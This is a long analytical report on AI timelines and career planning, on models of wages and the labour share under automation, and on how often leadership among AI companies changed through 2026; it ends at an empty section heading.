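The July essay also warns that believing in a freeze makes people behave badly now, because those who expect to keep whatever they hold when AGI arrives have a reason to take reckless bets, cut corners and oppose safety measures that might delay their gains. The essay's remedy is to give everybody a share of space that they cannot sell. When Russians received shares in state companies after the fall of the Soviet Union, they were free to sell them. Many sold cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled the companies. People could try to influence rules like these before AGI, while nobody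 owns distant parts of space.

Altruists have an especially strong reason to want unlimited money, because they can always find more people to help. But they could also spend it now, while few others are trying to influence AI. A rough calculation from the debate over Laine's essay compares the two uses of $1 million:

- **Saving it.** The world's wealth is about $500 trillion, so $1 million is one part in 500 million. Suppose the owner keeps that share through the transition. Few other rich people may care about the far future, so suppose also that the money buys ten times its proportionate influence over it, or one part in 50 million.
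- **Giving it away now.** Suppose donors will spend $10 billion on AI safety before the decisive period, and that another $10 billion would cut the risk of losing humanity's future by one percentage point. An extra $1 million would cut it by one in a million.

On these figures, giving now does about 50 times as much good. All the inputs except the estimate of world wealth are guesses. Saving would do more good if the extra $10 billion cut the risk by less than 0.02 percentage points.

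### What career advisers recommend

Most people who want to influence AI have more time to give than money. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours had since 2016 ranked risks from AI as the most pressing problem, and in 2025 it decided to concentrate on them. Its article *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) explains why. The staff thought AGI could plausibly arrive within a decade, much sooner than most of them had expected five years earlier, and they wanted to help people influence it before governments and companies settled the laws and norms. They called the decision a bet and accepted that other causes would get less of their attention.

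Until January 2026, the announcement mentioned AGI by 2030. 80,000 Hours now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, though it gives neither period more than a 50 percent chance. It still sees a reason to hurry, but its forecast offers little support for a deadline of two or three years.

In 80,000 Hours' *Why AGI could be here soon*, the organisation's co-founder Benjamin Todd explained why the years around 2030 matter so much. The computing power used to train AI was growing about fourfold a year, and better methods were making it about three times as effective each year. Sustaining both trends required an ever larger share of the world's money and researchers, so Todd expected them to hit limits between about 2028 and 2032. He expected that either AGI would arrive while these inputs were still growing fast, or progress would slow considerably.

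Todd thinks unusually good opportunities for influence could continue for one to ten years after AGI arrives, while companies and governments put the technology to use. He therefore recommends planning for a period of 4 to 15 years, and says spending one year to become 30 percent more productive is probably worthwhile.

That depends on how long the period turns out to be. If someone has an equal effect each year, and has none while studying, then:

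value of studying for a year ÷ value of starting at once = 1.3 × (years available − 1) ÷ years available

With 15 years available, the ratio is about 1.21, so studying is clearly better. With four years, it is 0.975, so studying leaves the person slightly worse off. The break-even point is about four years and four months. But Todd expects the most important moments to come when companies first release systems powerful enough to lock in certain futures. If those moments come late in the period, a year of preparation could be worth it even on the shortest timeline.

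He generally advises people under 24 to build "career capital" (skills, contacts and credentials) and people over 30 to use what they already have. People in between could do either.

Todd returned to this in May 2026 in an interview with Qureshi (2026), a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast. He set out three scenarios, the fastest with AGI by 2029 and the slowest with a decades-long plateau. He thinks not everyone has to bet on the fastest one, because people's influence peaks at different times. A senior official may be able to change policy this year but could have retired before a slow scenario plays out, while a new graduate can change very little now but might be running a government agency by 2045.

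Todd still takes the fast scenario seriously. Forecasters he respects gave about a 10 percent chance that AI would begin to automate AI research in 2026, and Jack Clark of Anthropic put the chance by the end of 2028 at 60 percent. Todd thinks automated research could then produce about five years of progress in one year.

He also told Qureshi that much of the useful work isn't technical. Organisations that work on AI risk need managers, communicators and people who understand government. People who keep their present jobs can donate, correct misconceptions or build political support for slowing down. In one of his examples, METR had about 30 promising projects but only enough staff for one or two each quarter, so finishing them all would take roughly four to eight years.

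More influence is not always better, though. Todd warns in 80,000 Hours' guide that it is unusually hard to know whether work in this field is helping or doing harm. People also disagree about whether someone worried about AI should ever work for a company that builds frontier models. Such an employee might make the company more careful or just help it move faster.

### If a few critical months matter most

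Some people in AI policy expect short bursts of activity to decide most of a person's impact. An argument that circulated in August 2026 uses invented numbers to illustrate this. In an ordinary career, someone might earn two points of impact a year for 30 years, for a total of 60. Spending six of those years studying would forgo 12 points, but would make up for the loss if it raised the yearly score afterwards to more than 2.5. If most of the 60 points instead came from a few months of crisis in the next four years, someone who was still studying would miss those points.

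The model is March 2020, when governments suddenly needed help responding to COVID-19. Some of the people who mattered most had spent years planning for a pandemic, while others had no special background but were well placed and reacted quickly. The recommendation for AI is to do useful work now while keeping enough contacts and free time to respond when a crisis comes. It also includes trying many small projects and rethinking plans every few months, since an idea that officials ignored in 2024 might interest them in 2026.

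Supporters of this approach point to people who became leading experts on a narrow policy question within a year. Those examples leave out anyone who tried just as hard and failed. The comparison with the pandemic also gives some support to slower careers, because officials in 2020 could use only plans that somebody had already written.

### Why nobody should plan for a single date

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that experts disagree too much for anyone to plan around one date. He forecasts the arrival of AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, and that doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80 percent range runs from 3 to 100 years away.

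Even people known for expecting AI soon are very uncertain about when it will arrive. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks 2028 is the most likely year for AI that matches top experts at nearly all mental work. But he gives only a 27 percent chance that it will arrive by then, and his 80 percent range extends past 2050. By his estimate, a plan that works only if such AI arrives by 2028 would fail almost three times in four.

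A book needs about five years to have a real effect, and Ord gives about a one-in-five chance that AI will transform the world within that time. A book therefore keeps about 80 percent of the value it would otherwise have, so Ord no longer thinks it is too late to write another. The same reasoning applies to founding an organisation or a field of research, which may achieve little for years and then grow quickly. In 2009, Ord and William MacAskill started Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income. More than 10,000 people have since joined.

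Ord wants governments and universities to prepare more for an early arrival, but he suspects that people already working on AI safety may be betting on it too heavily. By 2035, different companies could be leading, China might have a strong chip industry of its own, and voters could feel very differently about AI. A plan that depends on who runs the White House or OpenAI today might be useless by then. He also recommends spending less time on daily news about which company is ahead.

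A reader who replied to Ord accepted the uncertainty but thought most people in the field should still concentrate on short timelines. The reader saw a 25 percent chance that AI research would be fully automated within two and a half years, and a 50 percent chance within five. If AI came that soon, fewer people would have time to help, so each person's work would matter more. They would also know more about the companies and governments they were trying to influence. An early arrival would probably be more dangerous too, so their work could reduce the risk by more.

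These points about usefulness can matter more than the dates. Suppose a quick project is equally valuable whenever AI arrives, while a slow one is worthless if AI arrives before it is finished. At Ord's odds of one in five, the slow project needs to be only 1.25 times as good as the quick one to be the better choice. At the reader's odds of one in two, it needs to be twice as good. Now suppose quick work does five times as much good when AI comes early. The slow project would have to be 2.25 times as good at Ord's odds and six times as good at the reader's. (The two were forecasting slightly different events, so this is only a rough comparison.)

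People who agree on when AI will arrive can also disagree about what to do, because they disagree about how dangerous it is. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely may believe most of the risk comes from AI arriving suddenly, and so prepare for that. Someone who thinks humanity is almost certainly doomed if AI arrives soon might prefer to prepare for it arriving later, since they think their work could only make a difference then.

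Safety rules inside AI companies could be important within months, whereas influencing policy in China or in middle-sized countries is likely to take longer. Someone who prepares for advanced AI to arrive early can usually change plans if it doesn't, which is a good reason to do the urgent work first. But some slow work can't wait until the arrival date becomes clearer. Nobody can build a political movement in the last year before advanced AI arrives, and an international agreement may need many steps in sequence.

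### Acting now or learning first

A university student has published a simple model of this choice, with invented numbers. If AI arrives soon, starting work on AI safety at once produces 5 units of impact, while staying in education produces nothing. If AI takes longer, the person who rushed in produces only 2 units, because they never built a proper foundation, while the one who invested in skills produces 50. If p is the chance that AI arrives soon:

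value of acting now = 5p + 2(1 − p)

value of investing in skills = 0p + 50(1 − p)

If the chance of AI arriving early is 50 percent, acting now is worth 3.5 and investing is worth 25. At 80 percent, investing is still worth more, at 10 compared with 4.4. The two are equal when 2 + 3p = 50 − 50p, which gives p = 48 ÷ 53, or about 91 percent, so a person would have to be nearly certain that AI was coming soon for leaving education to make sense.

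That result comes almost entirely from the 50. The student's model assumes that preparation makes someone 25 times as effective in the longer case, which is a lot to expect from a degree. Other payoffs give very different answers:

| Assumption | Acting now (AI soon / later) | Investing (AI soon / later) | Break-even chance that AI comes soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's numbers | 5 / 2 | 0 / 50 | 91% |
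| Investing pays less | 5 / 2 | 0 / 10 | 62% |
| Early workers can still build skills later | 5 / 40 | 0 / 50 | 67% |
| Urgent work is ten times as valuable | 50 / 2 | 0 / 50 | 49% |
| Investing pays less and urgent work is four times as valuable | 20 / 2 | 0 / 10 | 29% |

With the student's numbers, Ord and the reader who disagreed with him should both recommend investing, because their forecasts of 20 and 50 percent are far below 91 percent. With the numbers in the last row, the same forecasts would lead to opposite advice. Anyone using the model should therefore think at least as hard about what they could achieve in each case as about when AI will arrive.

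The third row is probably closest to many people's real choice. A first job in the field teaches skills, and someone who takes it can go back to studying if AI progress slows. At even odds, acting now would then be worth 22.5 and investing 25, but the numbers are made up, so that gap is too small to settle the question. Personal fit could easily decide it. Todd thinks it is better to excel at something for two years than to spend four being mediocre at a job more directly related to AI.

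"Soon" also has to mean before the investment pays off, so a six-month course and a six-year doctorate need different values of p, even under the same forecast. By Ord's odds, a five-year project has a 20 percent chance of coming too late, and a six-month course would have a much smaller one.

In 2023 a researcher at a small AI safety organisation decided to plan as if he had four years before AI progress should substantially change his work, and three more before AI transformed the world beyond recognition. He deliberately set the four years below his median estimate. He had felt exhausted and rushed for much of the previous year, and suspected that this had made him less productive. So he compared himself to a student starting a four-year degree, in which each month is about 2 percent of the total. He planned to put about 70 percent of his effort into his current research and 20 percent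 into learning things with no immediate use.

By December 2026 most of his four years had passed. AI had begun to speed up research at Anthropic, but the world was still recognisable. Someone who started a two-year master's degree when he made his plan would have had more than a year to use it by now, but a six-year doctorate started then would be little more than half finished.

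## Whether people will go on earning a living from work

Economic ranks would freeze only if wages shrank to a negligible part of all income. Suppose workers save 10 percent of their wages and owners save 30 percent of their income from capital. If wages make up 60 percent of all income, they supply a third of new savings, so people who start with nothing can still acquire much of the new wealth. If wages fell to 25 percent of income, they would supply 10 percent of new savings, and at 5 percent of income, less than 2 percent. Few people could then live on what they already own. The poorer half of American households hold less than 3 percent of the country's wealth, according to a July 2026 speech on the website of the Bank for International Settlements.

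Pay could still rise while this happened, as long as output per worker grew faster than the labour share shrank.

### The evidence that capital has needed workers

Trammell and Patel's argument depends on machines becoming much better substitutes for people than they have been so far. *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy* (Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke, 2020) combines 2,419 estimates of this elasticity, which measures how easily capital replaces labour, from 77 studies published between 1961 and 2017. The estimates vary widely, mainly because researchers made different assumptions about how technology was changing. These assumptions matter because if a company buys more machines and its owners' share of income rises, the machines may have replaced workers easily, or somebody may have invented better machines. Knoblach and colleagues nevertheless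 rejected the common textbook assumption that the elasticity is exactly 1. Trammell takes the review as robust evidence that capital has not been a good substitute for labour in the United States.

Other evidence points the same way. Among countries with equally advanced technology, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares, as one would expect if machines lose value when there are too few people to run them. Growth in the richest economies has also been roughly steady. If machines could already multiply without workers, growth would keep accelerating, because every improvement in technology would let them multiply faster.

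Piketty's main evidence for the opposite view comes from Britain and France. In the mid-twentieth century both countries had unusually little capital relative to their output, yet capital's share of income dipped when it should have risen. Trammell replies that both governments regulated capital heavily then. He also cites the economist Matthew Rognlie, who found that the anomaly disappears when he leaves out housing and corrects for depreciation and changing prices.

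All these estimates come from economies in which people built, ran and repaired the machines. That is still true of the most advanced products. Trammell told Patel in June 2026 that, across the whole supply chain, owners of capital receive only about half of what Americans spend on domestically made computers and electronics. Nobody has been able to measure how well capital replaces labour when no part of the supply chain needs a person. The historical estimates are strong evidence against Piketty's account of the past, but they can't rule out that the future will be different.

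### How wages depend on the hardest tasks

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) divide all work into very small tasks and rank them by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. People can do every task, while machines can do only those below a limit that rises over time. The economy needs all the tasks, so a shortage of one holds back the rest.

Automation has two opposite effects on wages in this model. It makes the economy more productive, which raises the value of the tasks that only people can do. But it pushes workers into those remaining tasks. If too many crowd into them, some have to go back to jobs that machines can also do, where no employer will pay them more than the equivalent machine costs.

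The table below applies the model to 100 workers, using invented numbers. Each machine does as much as one worker at any task it can do, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5.

| Tasks machines can do | Number of machines | Wage (first row = 100) | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 300 | 100 | 57% |
| 90% | 300 | 49 | 25% |
| 90% | 1,900 | 177 | 19% |
| 100% | 1,900 | 49 | 5% |

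When machines can suddenly do 90 percent of tasks, wages halve, because 100 workers are too many for the tasks left. Wages start to recover once there are more than 900 machines, and return to their original level at about 1,350. By the third row, workers earn more than ever, although their share of income is only a third of what it was. Once machines can also do the last tenth of the tasks, a worker can earn only what a machine earns, and building more machines no longer raises wages.

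Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and investment in new capital. Workers can end up much worse off long before full automation if automation spreads to new tasks faster than owners build machines. They can recover if enough tasks remain that are hard to automate.

Whether enough tasks remain for people depends on how hard the hardest tasks are. The human brain has finite computing power, which suggests that there is an upper limit on the difficulty of tasks people can do. If so, machines eventually reach that limit and wages collapse, however much anyone saves. If there is no limit, wages can rise forever as long as very hard tasks are common enough. If those tasks are too rare, wages still eventually collapse.

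Korinek and Suh simulated four cases. In the first, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, and wages grow about as they have over the past century. Two others assume full automation within 20 years and within 5 years, the range the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gave for AGI in May 2023. The economy grows up to ten times as fast in these cases, but wages collapse as full automation approaches. In the last case, AI automates many office jobs at once and leaves a long tail of harder work, so wages fall sharply and later recover.

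Nobody knows how the difficulty of tasks is spread, so we can't tell from the simulations which case is real. But the last case should worry people who expect a steady transition. A recovery 15 years later would be little comfort to a worker who lived through the fall, even if it meant that no permanent underclass had formed.

When Korinek and Suh allowed workers' skills to differ in their model, an ever smaller group of stars earned ever higher wages, while machines made most other people's work nearly worthless. If the stars' wages kept up labour's total share of income, that would not help most people to rise.

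### Tasks that remain bottlenecks

Other economists expect people to go on earning wages even under full automation. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) summarises a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo, in which machines eventually do every task essential to growth and people keep only inessential work. Total wages end up no lower than before AGI, but labour's share of income approaches zero as computing power expands.

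This may differ from a wage collapse largely in the starting point of the comparison, though it sounds much more cheerful. In the example above, 100 workers with no machines would earn a wage of 49, the same as after full automation. Full automation therefore leaves them no worse off than they were without machines, but they lose everything they gained while their labour was still needed alongside machines, which is more than two thirds of their peak pay.

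*Some Simple Economics of AGI* adds another bottleneck, the cost of having people check what AI produces. An accounting firm might use AI to generate a thousand audits overnight and still need qualified people to find the wrong ones. This could keep many professionals employed for years. Trammell and Patel, however, discussed how the need for reliability could eventually lead firms to exclude people. A firm today may refuse to hand over nine tenths of a job to an AI that makes more mistakes than its staff. Once AI is faster and more accurate, the same firm may refuse to give a person even the last tenth, because the person would slow down or spoil the rest. Trammell also regards licensing rules and the habit of trusting only human judges as temporary obstacles.

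A smaller labour share can go with better pay. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that the falling labour share accounted for 16 percent of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019. They find that the share in the United States and eleven other industrial countries is still above the level at which wages would be highest, so more automation should raise pay. But in their model, wages fall if the share drops below that level.

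*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds two such turning points. When companies add AI to a fixed stock of buildings and equipment, the labour share of income falls if the elasticity of substitution between workers and AI is above 1. Wages fall only if the elasticity is above 1 divided by the share of income that goes to buildings and equipment. If that share is a third, the threshold is 3, so at any elasticity between 1 and 3 workers get higher pay but a smaller share of income. If AI is a perfect substitute for workers, the elasticity is infinite, and both wages and the labour share fall.

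### Whether wages could fall below the cost of living

The bleakest forecast comes from *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett, 2025), written for the research organisation Epoch AI. Barnett puts the chance that wages will fall too low to keep a person alive at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. He calls these guesses, and stresses that people could still live well on dividends, welfare or charity.

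Barnett argues that, in the short run, AI workers may multiply faster than the factories, railways and power lines they need. If AI increased the amount of labour tenfold while other capital only doubled, a standard model where workers receive 60 percent of income implies that wages would fall by almost half unless technology improved. Barnett thinks technology may well improve enough to prevent this, because AI would also speed up research and construction. Wages could then keep rising for many years.

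He is more pessimistic about the long run because nobody can manufacture more land. If labour and all other capital grow by a factor of m, then in his model:

new wage ÷ old wage = improvement in technology × m^(−c)

Here c is the share of income that goes to land and other resources in fixed supply. With no improvement in technology, wages change as follows:

| Resources' share of income | Labour and capital grow a thousandfold | They grow a millionfold |
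|---|---|---|
| 5% | −29% | −50% |
| 20% | −75% | −94% |

Resources take about 5 percent of income today. At that share, technology would only have to double productivity to cancel the effect of millionfold growth, so a wage crash within 20 years looks unlikely from this cause alone. But the formula assumes the share stays constant. If machines pushed up the price of land and energy until resources took 20 percent of income or more, wages would fall much further.

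Barnett's other reason for long-run pessimism is that technology can't improve forever. Productivity growth of just 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per unit of input by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. When improvement slows, scarcity becomes the main constraint. This is a good argument about the distant future, but it matters little to a worker deciding what to do before 2045.

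Some economists reply that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, meaning the work at which machines outperform them least. Barnett accepts this but denies that it guarantees a decent wage. If an AI can write a report for one cent, a person who takes a day to write one can still find work but will earn less than a cent a day.

Trammell's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Forethought, 2026) makes the hopeful case that people could gain from trading with robots, just as Italians earn more by trading with the rest of the world than they would if they were the only people in it. But Italians still have Italy's land and resources. Human workers could ignore the robots and go on working for one another only if they could still afford land, energy and tools, and in Barnett's scenario the robots' owners have outbid them for these.

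### Work that people want a person to do

Even perfect robots could not supply everything if customers sometimes insist on a human. Someone who wants to hear a person play the violin would still have to pay a person, even if a robot could play it flawlessly. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that society reserves for people, such as that of priests and judges. They find that enough of these jobs could keep wages growing even after machines could perform every task.

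Imas, who has studied this taste experimentally, thinks the example should be a doctor's visit rather than a performance. In his version, machines do all the paperwork and analysis, but the patient wants a doctor to deliver the diagnosis. If the automated part costs $10 and the patient pays another $90 for the doctor, most of the money still goes to a worker.

Imas told Patel about an experiment in which people bid real money for an art print. When only one copy existed, they bid much more for a print by a human artist than for one made by AI. When they heard there would be 500 copies, they bid much less for the human print, but their bids for the AI print didn't change. Imas concludes that buyers were paying for a connection with the artist. The result supports the idea that people will pay more for human work, but it also suggests that this premium shrinks when one person reaches many customers,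 as star performers do to get rich.

A premium is not enough to save the labour share, however. People spend on machine-made goods an amount equal to price times quantity. If machines double the quantity and the price falls by less than half, spending on those goods rises. If the price falls by more than half, spending drops and people have more left for concerts and doctors. Trammell illustrates this with a person whose satisfaction is:

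10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

K is the amount of machine-made goods per person and L the amount of human service. Machine-made goods can give a person up to 10 units of satisfaction, and human service at most 1. Suppose L stays at 1 because the number of people is limited. The middle column below shows labour's share of spending as K grows. In the last column, inventors also keep creating new kinds of goods, which raise the limit of 10 in proportion to K.

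| Machine-made goods per person | Labour share, same kinds of goods | Labour share, new kinds of goods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 12% | 5% |
| 5 | 52% | 2% |
| 10 | 99% | 1% |

A mild taste for human service can leave workers with nearly all income or almost none, depending on whether people get bored with what machines make. *Growth, Automation, and the Long-Run Share of Labor* (2021) reaches a similar condition in a model where workers keep moving into trades that machines haven't yet entered. Even then, labor's share of income vanishes unless people spend a growing part of their budgets on human-made goods as they get richer.

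### Why Trammell expects machines to win anyway

Trammell expects new goods to keep arriving. He suggests that an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would eventually have all the horses, cheese and yurts they wanted and would spend the rest of their money on singers. A thousand years later, spending on singers is still negligible, because inventors came up with cars and smartphones. Coca-Cola's original drink made up more than half of American soda sales in 1940 but less than a fifth today, although the company could limit its supply and many people were fond of it. Competitors invented hundreds of other drinks rather than flooding the market with a single rival.

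There is also some evidence from the whole economy. The economist Joachim Hubmer found that rich Americans spend a larger fraction of their money than poor Americans do on goods that take a lot of labour to produce. Capital goods have also become cheaper relative to what consumers buy. Both should have raised workers' share of national income as the country grew richer, but that share fell because companies kept finding new uses for capital.

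The customer's time may be an even bigger obstacle. Trammell notes that people who prefer a driverless taxi wouldn't take one with a driver even if it were free. A play also takes up an evening, so if machines made entertainment that people enjoyed much more, human actors might struggle to fill seats at any price.

Human service would also compete with other things that stay valuable when goods are plentiful, such as beaches and historical artefacts, which are also scarce. Countries might spend without limit on weapons to stay ahead of one another, and some people might always want more years of life. Mining alone makes up 1.2 percent of American output, slightly more than arts, entertainment and recreation combined, and wages in those fields come to less than 0.6 percent of output.

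These analogies are suggestive, but comparing a person to a soda is odd, because people rarely mind who made their drink and many do mind who comforts them when they are ill. Trammell concedes that viewers may always prefer to watch Lionel Messi or Magnus Carlsen, even after a vast research effort to produce something they like better. But if a few such stars received most of what people spent on human work, everyone else would be in much the same position as under a complete collapse.

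Imas thinks economists lack the evidence to settle this, because nobody has systematically measured how much extra customers would pay for a human in each job. He adds that in the early nineteenth century the economist David Ricardo correctly foresaw that machines would take over the jobs around him, but not the services people would spend their savings on. Imas expects that labour's share of income can stay high if customers value having a human in enough jobs, and that otherwise machines will replace workers as they replaced horses.

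### Objections to the zero labour share

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI may raise the capital share but thinks Trammell and Patel are too quick to conclude that capital will take all income. He argues that labour's share falls to zero only if machines replace people perfectly in every task or capital keeps growing without limit. He finds it more plausible that the capital share would climb to 60, 70 or 80 percent and stop. Wages would then still matter, and training and wage subsidies would still work.

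His reason is that investors stop building machines when the return gets too low. Suppose savers want a return of 3 percent a year for putting off spending, and AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value a year because better models keep appearing. A $100,000 machine must then earn $33,000 a year to be worth buying. For capital to grow without limit, every additional machine must earn that much, however many already exist. The rapid progress that makes machines good substitutes for workers also makes them obsolete sooner.

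The point about obsolescence is weaker than it looks, because hardware loses value quickly when the same money buys a better machine a year later. The total work machines can do may therefore keep growing even as each machine loses value. Trammell told Patel that one robot might become a hundred within a year. He added that the price of robots could be falling very fast at the same time, so part of Albrecht's argument still holds.

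*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) says the economy "breaks away" when income from machines and AI workers generates enough saving to pay for further automation. Until then, automation can undermine itself, because workers who lose their jobs stop saving, which leaves less money to invest. Albrecht is right that nothing guarantees a breakaway. Trammell and Patel's January 2026 note assumes the breakaway has already happened, by making abundant capital part of the definition of full automation.

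Albrecht also attacks their proposed remedy, a worldwide tax on capital. If savers insist on a 4 percent return after tax, a 50 percent tax means a new machine has to return 8 percent. Companies then build fewer machines, and wages fall as long as machines still make workers more productive. International agreement wouldn't solve this, because people could avoid the tax by spending their money instead of saving it.

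Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, objects that a government can give the revenue to workers, and that even a very small tax would pay for a great deal in such a rich economy. He also thinks Albrecht misses the point by asking how easily capital replaces labour in a world where it already has. That criticism is fair for what Albrecht writes about such a world, but most of his argument concerns the decades before it. Mowshowitz also quotes Albrecht's admission that he had responded to only a small part of the essay and had no good intuition about what would happen across galaxies in a thousand years.

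Mowshowitz agrees that extreme inequality follows from Trammell and Patel's premises. His main complaint is that those premises leave out the most important problems. Trammell and Patel assume that people survive, control the AIs and can still make sensible investment decisions. They also assume that courts protect property on any scale and that AIs own none of it. If AIs could own property, they would be the best investors and would end up with nearly everything, so human shareholders would lose out to AIs just as human workers would.

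If people did somehow keep control, Mowshowitz wouldn't mind the inequality much. He would happily accept a thousand times his present wealth and a life without ageing while others owned galaxies. Patel thinks such differences are wrong in themselves, so estimates of the labour share can't settle their disagreement.

### What the figures show so far

Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026) reports that American workers face few job openings and slow wage growth despite an investment boom. According to Briefly's summary of the article, employees' wages and benefits fell from 58 percent of gross domestic income in 1980 to 51.4 percent in the third quarter of 2025. The decline began long before today's AI. If it continued at its average pace of about 0.15 percentage points a year, the share would take roughly three centuries to reach 5 percent.

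Patel puts the labour share at about 60 percent, higher than the 51.4 percent figure, which leaves out what self-employed people earn from their work. Statisticians disagree about how to count those earnings. Imas cites research by Atkinson finding that the labour share hasn't fallen under constant accounting rules. A change of a few points could therefore come from definitions as easily as from technology.

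Employment shows no sign of collapsing either. In June 2026 Imas said that the share of Americans of prime working age with jobs was the highest on record apart from the peak in 2000. He also cited research from the Budget Lab at Yale that found hardly any effect of AI on the labour market as a whole, apart from a possible slowdown in the hiring of junior programmers. But the quality of jobs can decline slowly without the total number falling. American telephone companies automated the work of their operators between about 1920 and 1940, and many of the operators found other jobs at lower pay.

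Forecasts of full automation don't narrow the range much. Trammell still cites the large 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose median date was just after 2100. Hinton gave a range of 5 to 20 years in 2023, which means between 2028 and 2043. Imas mentions a recent comparison of economists' labour market forecasts that found disagreement in every direction.

A better early sign would be a product that needs no workers anywhere in its supply chain. Trammell recommends adding up the payments to workers and to capital at every stage, from the mine to the shop. For American computers and electronics, capital's share has been steady at around 50 percent, even though the factories use many robots. If that share began to rise towards 100 percent, machines would be replacing the people who design, build and maintain other machines, which has not happened before.

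The price of computing power could help show whether people are running out of uses for what machines produce. For decades it fell so fast that computing's share of the economy shrank even as the number of transistors grew at least a trillionfold, according to research Patel cites. But by June 2026, renting an Nvidia H100 chip cost more than it had three years earlier, even though much better chips had come out since. Patel and Imas think this is because better models have made each chip more useful. If spending on computing kept growing faster than the economy for many years, that would support Trammell's forecast over one in which people earn good wages as violinists and nurses.

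Neither sign is reliable alone. A chip designer with few competitors can raise its prices, which increases capital's share of income in the supply chain without replacing any workers. A chip shortage can also push up rents for a year or two. If hours of human work per computer fell while capital's share rose across many industries, that would be much harder to explain in these ways.

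## How settled the AI industry is at the end of 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been at or near the front of AI since 2023, but their order keeps changing. That makes it hard to pick the eventual winner to work for or invest in. An investor who can spread money across all the leaders only needs the same group to stay ahead, and there is much better evidence that it will.

### How often first place changes

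OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of ability, for about a year after its release in March 2023. According to Epoch AI, the second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. The Decoder counts 17 changes of leader since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, with a median lead of about seven weeks.

That count includes times when a company beat its own record. Google set a record with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and OpenAI beat it in December with GPT-5.2 Pro. OpenAI then broke its own record three times before Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place in June 2026. On Epoch AI's list, the leading model changed five times over those months but the leading company changed only twice, and OpenAI led for six months in a row.

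If three equally good companies had the same chance of setting each new record, about two thirds of the records would move the lead to a different company, or three or four out of every five records. Two or fewer changes in five records would still happen about 20% of the time, so this short run is weak evidence that leading makes a company more likely to stay ahead.

The lead changed faster in the autumn on a separate index run by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version on 27 October, Claude Opus 5.5 was first with 58 points, one ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took the lead the next day with 59 (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026), though only selected users could try it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November and regained first place with 65 (Artificial Analysis,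 *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*).

Google had recently been well behind. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) describes Google's return to the top three at the end of September, after more than seven months in which the company released only its cheaper Flash models.

The winner also depends on the test. In the second week of November, Google held the top two places on Arena, where people vote between anonymous answers, followed by Meta and then Anthropic, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). Fable 5.2 was probably too new to have enough votes. Later that month, GPT-6.2 Astra came first on a test of high-value professional work described in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026). Even within the Artificial Analysis index, models from five companies each came first on at least one of the nine component tests in October.

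Elon Musk's company xAI, part of SpaceX since February, was further back. On 10 November Musk said its coming model, Grok 4.8, was "not as good" as Opus 5.5, but predicted that Grok 5 would pass Opus 5.5 within two or three months. International Business Times UK reported the remarks that month in *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival...*. The admission is more credible than the prediction, since Musk had no commercial reason to say his own model was worse. Even if Grok 5 does pass Opus 5.5, that may not put xAI first, because Opus 5.5 had already lost first place when he spoke.

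### Customers and revenue

The lead in revenue has changed only once. Companies usually report a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's run rate at $13 billion in August 2025 and a little over $40 billion a year later. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026, so it overtook OpenAI during those seven months.

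The revenue ranking of Anthropic and OpenAI could change again. Anthropic reported run-rate revenue of $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). A month later, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put OpenAI at about $70 billion. If these figures are comparable, OpenAI added nearly $30 billion in about three months while Anthropic added $16 billion. According to Ehsan's *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (2026), Anthropic warned in its filing that its growth may slow. But forecasts in this industry have been both too high and too low. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) reports that Anthropic reached its revenue target for the end of 2026 eight months early.

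Anthropic gained on OpenAI among business customers before it did in total revenue. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures estimated in December 2025 that OpenAI's share of business spending on access to language models had fallen from 50 percent in 2023 to 27 percent, while Anthropic's had risen from 12 to 40 percent. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it isn't neutral, but Anthropic's later revenue fits the estimate.

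| Measure | Leader in 2023 | Latest leader | Changes of company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, on Epoch's index | OpenAI | Anthropic and OpenAI, about level in November 2026 | At least five |
| Revenue | OpenAI | Anthropic, October 2026 | One |
| Business spending on models | OpenAI | Anthropic, end of 2025 | One |

For the first row, Globaia gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174 on Epoch's index, and Parekh gives OpenAI the same score.

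### Models age faster than the companies that make them

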